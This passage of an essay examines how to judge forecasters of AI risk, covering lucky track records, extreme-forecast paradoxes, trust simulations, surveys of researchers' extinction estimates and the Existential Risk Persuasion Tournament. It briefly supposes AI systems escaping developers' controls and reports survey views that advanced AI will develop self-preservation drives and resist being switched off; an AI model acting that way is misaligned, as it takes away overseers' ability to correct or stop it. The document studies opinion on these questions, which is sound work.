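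A guesser's chance of getting all ten right is 0.5 to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024, so on average about 0.97 of the 990 guessers will have a perfect score. An expert's chance is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 10.7%, so on average about 1.07 of the 10 experts will have one. The probability that a perfect scorer is an expert is therefore

$$\frac{1.07}{1.07+0.97}\approx 53\%$$

An expert is 110 times as likely as a guesser to get a perfect score, but there are 99 times as many guessers, so someone with a perfect score is only slightly more likely to be an expert than a guesser. The table shows the same calculation for other records.

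| Record | Guessers expected to have it | Experts expected to have it | Chance that someone with it is an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right out of 1 | 495 | 8 | 1.6% |
| 10 right out of 10 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 53% |
| 20 right out of 20 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 99% |
| 18 or more right out of 20 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 91% |

Requiring a perfect score on twenty questions rules out nearly all the lucky guessers, but it usually rules out all ten experts too, because there is only about an 11% chance that any of them gets every question right. Allowing up to two mistakes finds about two of the experts on average, and few guessers do that well. Someone with a long record that includes a couple of errors is more likely to be an expert than someone with a short, flawless one.

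A person credited with foreseeing a surprising event usually has a record like the one in the table's first row. People look for someone who predicted the event after it happens, which in effect scores everybody on one question. Some people may also predict that kind of event all the time. Suppose 5% of the guessers forecast a crash every year, and half of the experts predict the one that happens. About 50 guessers and 5 experts would then have predicted it, so a person who did would have about a 9% chance of being an expert.

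These figures depend on the assumptions, and realistic changes mostly make them worse. If the non-experts are right 60% of the time instead of 50%, a perfect score out of ten implies only a 15% chance of expertise. If they are right 50% of the time but the same ten experts are among 100,000 people, the chance is about 1%. Many thousands of people have posted predictions about AI, so some of them will have impressive short records whatever happens. Reporters will easily find people who warned of a disaster if an AI system causes one next year, or sceptics who predicted bankruptcies if AI companies fail instead.

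### Many predictions that depend on one fact

The calculation was for ten unrelated questions, but questions about AI are usually related. A register might include questions about whether, by a certain date, an AI will pass a difficult mathematics exam, write most of a company's software, run a small business unaided, or double its developer's revenue. The answers will mostly be yes if AI progress is fast and mostly no if it is slow.

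In the extreme case, all ten answers depend only on the speed of progress. A guesser who thinks progress will be fast says yes to all ten questions, and gets a perfect score if that one guess is right. About 495 guessers and 8 experts would get a perfect score, so a perfect scorer would have a 1.6% chance of being an expert, the same as if the register had asked one question. If the ten answers depended on three unrelated facts, about 124 guessers and 5 experts would get a perfect score, and the chance would be 4%. Adding another ninety questions about the same three facts wouldn't change that chance.

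This affects optimists and pessimists about AI equally. People who always say yes will seem to have foresight when progress is fast, as will people who always say no when it is slow. Fast progress also can't show who is right among people who expect it but disagree about what comes after. Prakash Narayanan's score, for example, would rise together with the scores of people who expect rapid progress to kill everyone.

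A register could avoid part of this problem by asking questions whose answers don't depend much on how fast AI progresses. For example, it could ask whether AI will do most of the work of programmers before it does most of the work of call-centre staff, or whether a safety method that works on one generation of models will still work on the next. Comparing people only with others who expected the same speed would also help. If fifty forecasters all expected fast progress, the general pace can't explain why one of them was repeatedly right about which abilities would lag behind.

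### Why a correct extreme forecast can be a bad sign

In the example of the thousand people, a correct answer always raised the chance that someone was an expert, if only slightly. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, found that a correct forecast of an extreme event can lower that chance. They derive this from a formal model, and report that two laboratory experiments and data on professional economists are consistent with it.

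The economists' forecasts came from a Wall Street Journal survey. About 50 economists took part, and Denrell and Fang used the predictions made from July 2002 to July 2005, according to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), which draws on a Boston Globe article. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. Economists who had correctly called more extreme outcomes were less accurate overall.

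In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) told the Harvard Business Review that the economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst record overall. His forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, made the most accurate forecast in the last period by predicting high inflation when most of his colleagues expected low inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

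Each economist took part in at most about a dozen rounds over the three years, and a few bad quarters could ruin anyone's average. That count assumes the survey was quarterly, as Denrell describes it, and not half-yearly, as FT Alphaville does. But there is good reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere, because forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme calls, as Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*.

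Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 2% of outcomes are 2 or higher. Two forecasters see the same clue, which is the true outcome plus a random error with the same spread. The best forecast is half the clue, because half of the clue's variance is error. The careful forecaster halves the clue, and the overreactor reports it unchanged.

Over many cases, the overreactor's average squared error is 1 and the careful forecaster's is 0.5. But when the outcome is exactly 2, the chance of having forecast 2 or more is 50% for the overreactor and 2% for the careful forecaster. A search for people who foresaw that outcome will therefore mostly find overreactors. Overreactors predict 2 or more in about 8% of cases, and about four in five of those warnings are false.

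Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, ran a similar test with three invented forecasters and 10,000 simulated outcomes. The first forecaster knew everything anyone could know in advance about each outcome. The second always predicted the long-run average. The third, the "extremist", had the same knowledge as the first but added 2.5 to every forecast, a large error on a scale where only one outcome in twenty exceeds 1.64.

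| Forecaster | Average squared error, all outcomes | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst over all outcomes, but anyone who looked only at the extreme outcomes would rank the extremist first. Lerch and colleagues found the same thing in real data when they compared four statistical models of American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that did best over the whole period lost first place on every measure when they scored only the roughly 10% of quarters with very low growth or very high inflation.

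People who expect others to check their forecasts only after a disaster have a reason to exaggerate, because they get credit if the disaster comes and nobody checks if it doesn't. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes this incentive and recommends grouping forecasts by what people predicted instead of by what happened. For people who warn of AI disasters, that means checking the calibration of all their warnings, including those that no disaster followed. The same check works for sceptics who give low probabilities to AI achievements.

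#### When the finding does not apply

Lerch and colleagues varied how predictable the outcomes were. When the available information nearly determined the outcome, the best forecaster also came first on the extreme cases, and the paradox disappeared. Denrell similarly contrasts share trading, where an unskilled trader can have a spectacular year, with the Olympic 100 metres, which an unskilled runner will not win, however lucky.

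AI involves both sorts of prediction. Some measures of AI ability have risen fairly steadily, and a person who foresaw a surprising result by extending such a trend may have had good information that others ignored. Whether a superintelligence would kill everyone is much harder to predict from the available information, so the warning about lucky extremists applies more strongly to predictions about that.

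Some forecasts also become famous without being extreme. Denrell regards Nate Silver, who correctly called all 50 states in the 2012 presidential election, as a good forecaster. Silver mostly said what others were saying, but more precisely. The finding is about people whose ordinary forecasts are poor. If someone has called several extreme events and is also accurate the rest of the time, their full record is good evidence of skill.

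Average accuracy may be the wrong standard for catastrophes, because missing a disaster does far more harm than a false alarm. Someone who gives many false alarms but catches the real disaster might therefore be worth listening to. I think this is a reason to use the overreactor's warnings after correcting them, but not to believe them as stated. In the example above, the overreactor and the careful forecaster had the same information, and a listener who knew the overreactor's habits could halve every forecast. To learn those habits, the listener would need the whole record, including the quiet years.

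### When everyone can see everyone's record

Goldman thought track records were the most promising evidence for a novice, provided the novice could obtain and understand them. Huang's *Track Records* describes a computer simulation in which both conditions hold. Every agent can see everyone's complete and correct record, but the community can still fail to recognise its experts.

The agents try to work out how often a coin lands heads. The true rate is 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, and each agent assigns a probability to each of these possibilities. A round goes as follows.

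1. Each agent predicts a toss, sees the result and gets a Brier score. An agent who is evenly split between 20% and 40% predicts a 30% chance of heads, and scores 0.49 if the coin lands heads and 0.09 if it lands tails.
2. Each agent updates its six probabilities. An ideal reasoner would do this by the rules of probability, but every agent makes random errors, which are larger for some agents than for others. These differences make some agents more expert.
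3. Each agent ranks everyone by average score so far and picks the best performers as informants. The choosiest agents consult only the top 5%, and the least choosy consult the top half.
4. Each agent mixes its own conclusion with the average of its informants' conclusions:

$$P_{\text{new}} = c\,P_{\text{own}} + (1-c)\,P_{\text{informants}}$$

The weight *c* differs between agents. An agent with *c* = 1 ignores everyone else, and an agent with *c* = 0 only copies. Agents see their informants' conclusions but not the tosses behind them.

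For comparison, Huang also ran a version in which every agent had *c* = 1, so agents ranked each other but never changed their beliefs because of the rankings. She measured how accurate the agents' beliefs were and how closely an agent's standing in the community (roughly, how much other agents with good judgment relied on it) matched its accuracy. The results are averages over 600 runs of 100 rounds each.

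When agents consulted the best performers, their beliefs were less accurate on average than when they ignored each other. Standing was also much less closely related to accuracy, so an outsider who trusted the community's most respected members would have done worse.

After a few tosses, some poor reasoners have excellent scores by luck, and because everyone can see those scores, many agents adopt the poor reasoners' mistaken beliefs. Later the records contain enough tosses to be informative, but by then the agents' beliefs are so similar that their scores hardly differ. Huang gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and two agents, one who believes the chance of heads is 70% and one who believes it is 72%. By my arithmetic, it would take about 8,400 tosses to tell which of them is more accurate by a standard test (a gap of two standard errors). If the second agent believed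 the chance was 50%, about 84 tosses would be enough.

Huang tested two remedies. In the first, agents consulted nobody until the 51st round. This greatly improved accuracy, and standing matched accuracy as closely as it did when agents never consulted each other, though the match weakened later as beliefs converged. In the second, half of the agents chose their informants at random. This kept opinions more varied and slightly improved both accuracy and its match with standing, but the agents who chose at random sometimes took advice from poor reasoners.

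Both remedies are hard to apply outside a simulation. Huang points out that some fields produce few predictions to score, and that researchers often can't wait for more. Choosing informants at random benefits the community, but each researcher does better by consulting people with good records.

AI risk has both difficulties. Few questions about it have been resolved, many of those depend on the speed of progress, and people who were right early have already gained large followings. A register could at least ask forecasters for their own estimates before showing them anyone else's, and score those first estimates separately. Hinton has given separate figures for AI risk with and without taking other people's views into account, so this is possible.

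Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman reached a more favourable result with a similar model, which Huang describes. Their agents also estimate a proportion, by combining their own observations with other agents' estimates. After each round the agents learn the true answer, and those whose estimates were accurate become slightly more likely to consult the same agents again. Over time the most reliable agents come to rely on their own observations, and the unreliable agents learn to consult the most reliable ones.

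Huang attributes the difference to three features of their model. Agents learn slowly, so they try many informants almost at random before they settle on any. They find out only how the informants they consulted performed, so one lucky agent can't attract the whole community at once. And they learn how many informants to consult as well as which ones, which lets the best agents stop consulting anyone. Huang thinks real science lies somewhere between the two models.

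Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, also had simulated agents gradually give more weight to peers who outperformed them, but used real people's probability judgements as inputs. The agents learned to defer to better performers, and learned faster when they shared information about reputations. Learning quickly whom to defer to helps when early scores are informative, but it does harm in Huang's model because the early scores there are not.

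Bruner and Holman's agents also have the advantage of learning the true answer after every round. Huang's agents see only individual tosses and never learn the coin's true bias. People who follow AI are more like Huang's agents. They can see whether a model passed a test or escaped from its developer's controls, but they never learn what the probability of catastrophe was.

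## Surveys of how AI researchers' views on risk are spread

Nobody can score forecasts of extinction yet, but a survey can show how many people hold each view, and so how isolated a dissenter is. The longest-running surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has asked them nearly the same questions four times since 2016.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The latest edition of AI Impacts' survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 and reports answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes the method. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had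 invited by mistake.

Respondents to the extinction question estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This would include a world in which people survive but never regain control of their future. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that each respondent gets one of three versions of the question at random, one of which covers only the next hundred years. All respondents also answer a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. The 2016 figure in the table, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), is for that question.

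| Answers collected | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or similar | Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% ("extremely bad" outcome) | by 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | at least 5% | by 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | by 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | by 2042 |

The median answer (the middle one when all are put in order) doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean (the average) rose much less. The mean was 16.2% in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and 18.3% a year later.

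The median exaggerates the change because people answer in round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%. In the latest survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two or three in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%. The 2023 survey was already close to this point, with between 38% and 51% of respondents giving at least 10%, depending on the question (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

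### How small the minorities are

Across all three versions of the latest question, the mean was 18.2%, nearly twice the median, because a minority gave high estimates. Portfolio reports that 26% of respondents gave at least 25%, so another 25% gave something from 10% up to 25%, and 49% gave less than 10%. If the lowest group averaged 3% and the middle group 13%, for example, the top group would have to average about 52% to produce the overall mean, and would account for about three-quarters of it. Whether the most worried people say 30% or 90% therefore greatly affects the mean but not the median.

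These figures also limit how many respondents can be as pessimistic as Yampolskiy. If more than about 12% had answered 99% or higher, the mean would be above 18.2% even if everyone else had given the lowest answer their group allows. The real share is almost certainly far smaller, because the others are unlikely to have all answered that low.

Those who say exactly zero are among the 49% who gave less than 10%. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which leaves about 35% of all respondents who expected a good outcome and put the chance of an extremely bad one below 5%. Many people would call this large group confident, although AI Impacts summed up the results by saying that there were few confident optimists or pessimists.

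On the latest figures, at least half of researchers put the risk at 10% or more. One in four put it at 25% or more, and Amodei would be among them if he gave his 25% in answer to this question. "A few people outside the mainstream" describes only those with the very highest or lowest estimates. Even in 2016, 29% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably broadly correct, and 50% thought it probably wasn't.

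Opinion on what to do is more evenly split than opinion on the risk. When the latest survey asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the present one. More safety research is much more popular, with 72% in favour, compared with 68% in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and 47% in 2016. That support doesn't imply much fear of extinction, since the 2021 survey's broad definition of AI safety included making systems more robust and trustworthy.

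### Familiarity with safety research

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for what separates worried experts from unworried ones. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those invited had published papers at NeurIPS. The rest were doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

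Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from safety research:

- the *alignment problem*, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests;
- *scalable oversight*, or ways to supervise systems as they become more capable than their supervisors;
- *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on;
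- *coherent extrapolated volition*, the proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

They also rated their knowledge of four machine-learning concepts and their agreement with nine statements about AI. Field based the statements on objections that researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. The table gives five of the statements, with average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

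| Statement | Share of all who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
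| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, a cluster Field calls the view of AI as a "controllable tool". People who agreed with one of the last two statements also tended to agree with the other, which Field calls the view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent". These are clusters of beliefs, and they don't show that experts fall into two camps. The average academic was near the middle of the scale on four of the five statements. Since 43% of participants agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

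Many participants knew little about safety research. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives the 21% as the share who had heard of it.) The participants least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about AI risk. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

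In this sample, people familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.23, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity are associated with only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

A few safety researchers may also account for part of the gap between 15% and 41%. Every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. If so, their average of 1.29 on the statement about turning AIs off means that none of them agreed with it. About 20 to 26 participants knew scalable oversight well, and three or four of these agreed with the statement. If all seven safety researchers were in this group, removing them would raise the 15% to a little over 20%. With so few people,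 the remaining gap could easily be chance.

### Whether knowledge raises concern

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. But familiarity and concern would also be correlated if people who already worry about AI seek out the literature, or if jobs in AI safety attract worried people and then teach them the vocabulary. Sceptics could use the same survey to argue that people worry because they don't understand how the systems work, since the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning, but that argument would be no better supported.

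Knowing a term is also a poor measure of understanding the idea behind it. Most participants didn't know the phrase "instrumental convergence", yet 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, one of the idea's main predictions. Knowing a term may mostly reflect time spent among people who use it. For example, Yudkowsky coined "coherent extrapolated volition", so someone who knows that term has probably read him or his followers.

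The larger 2023 AI Impacts survey gives little support to the theory that knowledge raises concern. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave a median risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Medians are coarse, and thinking about a subject isn't the same as reading the research on it, but if knowledge had a strong effect, the two medians should have differed somewhat.

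Field's survey also included a small experiment. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three texts were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people finished the experiment, about 22 per text, so it could have detected only a large effect. Reading an excerpt for five minutes is also a weak substitute for knowing the literature on AI risk.

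A longer experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would recruit machine-learning specialists who knew little about AI safety, paying enough to attract those with no interest in it, and randomly assign them to a course of several weeks on either the safety literature or an unrelated technical subject. They would test understanding by setting problems instead of asking people whether they recognised a term. They would measure concern before the course, after it and a year later. If knowledge raises concern, the safety group should become more worried than the other group. If concerned people seek out the literature, the two groups should remain similarly worried, but people who were worried at the start should read more about AI safety in their own time.

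Each group would need about 250 people to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 points on a scale like Field's. A third group would have to study the best criticisms of the safety literature. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether participants had learned something true or had just spent several weeks reading persuasive, one-sided writing.

### Where the arguments divide

If ignorance explained most of the disagreement, opponents should mainly dispute facts. *Why They Disagree* tests something close to this, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. Two models did each task separately, a third combined their results, and two people checked the output for thirty speakers.

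The researchers found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. They then used the models to look for the premises that clashed within those pairs. They called a clash a *root* disagreement if settling the other clashes wouldn't remove it.

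The table compares how often each type of premise appeared in the arguments with how often it was the root of a disagreement. The figures for definitions are what remains after subtracting those for the other four types.

| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A personal AI assistant would block persuasion by hostile AIs (LeCun) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
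| Forecast | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves (Yampolskiy) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | New technologies have always led to countermeasures (LeCun) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Human extinction would be unacceptable (both) | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | Controlling a superintelligence permanently means building a perpetual safety machine (Yampolskiy) | 5.5% | 4.1% |

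Causal claims and forecasts made up only about 40% of the premises but were at the root of about two-thirds of the disagreements. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree on seven points, and four of these disagreements would disappear if they agreed on whether AI will become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Another root disagreement is whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage when one fails.

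The mechanism pessimists cited most often, in 14 arguments by 12 speakers, was a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for people. Ten optimists replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon. Others argued that AI would lack the drives that make living things dangerous, because it is designed and not evolved. Field's participants disagreed on much the same questions, namely whether AI will have goals of its own and whether people could switch it off. Someone could know every fact about present AI systems and still take either side, so it is less surprising that technical knowledge doesn't settle the disagreement.

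The 9,182 pairs are much less evidence than they seem, because they come from only 193 conclusions. The researchers allowed for this in their margins of error, and the excess of causal disagreements remained clear, at 11.5 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 16.9). A harder problem is that speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unsaid, so the models had to infer them and may have missed conflicts over values. The researchers answer that other opposing experts argued for months in a structured exchange, where such conflicts had time to surface, and still differed mainly over causes and forecasts. Those experts also hardly converged, which is a further reason to doubt that unfamiliarity with the other side's case is the main problem.

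One podcaster chose all of these guests, so the 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions don't show how common each view is among researchers.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

The choice of respondents can change the result a great deal. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question, and their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 2023 figure. Most people who go to such an event are already interested in the subject. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI laboratories, several of whom spoke openly of extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative.

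AI Impacts tries to avoid this by writing to every author it can find, paying them, and describing the subject vaguely as the future of AI progress. Still, nine in ten of the people it wrote to last time didn't answer. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be about 34%, instead of the 51% in the survey. If they were five times as likely to reply, it would be about 17%. So the true share could be below half, but it would be tiny only if selection were extreme. Selection could also work in the other direction. Portfolio notes that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names.

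The wording of the questions also affects the answers. Respondents to the latest survey gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave even odds that every occupation could be automated by 2098, 56 years later, although the two events sound nearly the same. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the wording of the extinction question promotes the idea of an existential threat.

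Researchers rarely bring up extinction themselves, which gives that objection some support. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. But a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% found AI-made false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

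Changing what counts as a catastrophe has a similar effect. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts who judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The panel's definition included financial losses of over $100 billion, which helps explain why this result sounds far more alarming than anything from AI Impacts.

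Respondents may also not mean their numbers literally. Few of them practise forecasting, and AI Impacts discusses the worry that someone who says 5% may mean something closer to 0.01%. If so, the lower answers, and perhaps the median, could be much too high. This is less likely to explain the answers of the quarter who said 25% or more, since few people would say 25% to mean "almost never".

The answers from December 2024 are also getting old. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported in November that people in that community now feared the worst within the next few years rather than in about a decade, and that some former sceptics had partly changed their minds. It is unclear whether researchers in general have changed their views as much. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October, according to Playtech's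 *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

Even a perfectly worded survey that everybody answered would measure only what researchers believe. The year by which researchers gave even odds of machines outdoing people at every task moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, though the question hardly changed. Part of the shift may come from the wider pool of researchers in 2023, but much of it probably reflects a year of surprising progress. Someone who said 2047 in 2022 gave a much earlier date than the median, but a year later 2047 was the median. The 2022 survey could have shown that this person's view was unusual, but not that the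 field would soon move towards it.

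## Forecasting tournaments that compare accuracy with views on risk

Unlike a survey, a forecasting tournament can test whether people who are more worried about extinction predict better or worse than those who are less worried. This works if the same participants estimate the risk of extinction and also answer questions that will soon be settled. The largest attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute's chief scientist is Philip Tetlock.

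### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

About half of the 169 participants were *superforecasters*, people chosen for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, usually on questions that resolved within two years. The other 80 were *domain experts*, chosen for knowledge of a subject: 32 on AI, 12 on biological threats, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, announced questions about the next three years, the next ten, and thirty years or more.

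*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate biological risk, describes how the tournament worked. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and after another debate everyone forecast again individually. The organisers also gave prizes for written arguments that persuaded other people. On the long-run questions, the institute also paid participants for predicting each other's forecasts, since it couldn't wait until 2100 to pay them for accuracy.

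The hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce an agreed estimate, as Scott Alexander explains in *The Extinction Tournament*, but the two groups didn't reach one. The median expert ended with a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and the median superforecaster with 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. The median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

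Some of that gap came from doubts about whether powerful AI would arrive at all. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume it would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction from AI rose more than fourfold, to about 1%, which is still well below the experts' figure. Some of the gap may also have come from differences in how dangerous participants thought the world was in general, since people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war.

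Participants in the tournament had money at stake and exchanged millions of words, but they didn't converge. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, calls this the tournament's most puzzling scientific question. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest it happened because participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

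That pattern has another possible explanation. Someone who thinks AI will be fairly harmless until it surpasses people, and lethal afterwards, would honestly make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The proposed mechanism also applies to people who gave very low estimates for 2100, since they were just as safe from embarrassment.

### What the resolved questions showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Those 38 covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what AI systems actually achieved. The figures come from *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* by the Forecasting Research Institute.

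| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

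Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. If a group's forecasts had been neither too low nor too high, it would have given AI, on average, about a 50% chance of doing at least this well. The olympiad result surprised them most, although Yudkowsky and Christiano had already publicly put odds on it.

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. The climate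 experts and the AI experts were different people, so the pattern doesn't come from a single optimistic group. Specialists may tend to expect a lot of progress in their own subject.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

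Individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed the current trend would continue. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits simple methods. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individuals, more than five times the largest gap between groups. Someone using these forecasts would therefore have gained much more by combining them all than by picking the right kind of forecaster.

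### What the near-zero correlation can exclude

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy in predicting events in 2024 with their view of long-run risk up to 2100. For every risk it examined, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant, so the more accurate forecasters did not appear to be more or less worried than the others.

With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero has a margin of error of about 0.15. The margin may be wider, because 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. If the comparison covers only the roughly 110 people who stayed, the margin is about 0.19.

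A score on 38 questions also depends partly on luck, which weakens any measured correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, the measured correlation would be half the true one. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry could then produce a measured value of 0.15, which the data can't rule out. With a correlation of 0.3, the more skilled of two randomly chosen participants would be the more worried one about 60% of the time. The result is still evidence against the claim that good forecasters are nearly all alarmed about AI, or nearly all dismissive of it.

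We can learn much less from the correlation between accuracy and worry about whether a few unusual people are right. If three of the 169 participants were two standard deviations above average in both, they would raise the overall correlation by only about 0.07, well within the margin of error. Three exceptionally accurate sceptics would be just as hard to detect. The institute would have to look at individual records to find either group, and 38 questions, many of them easy, are too few for that.

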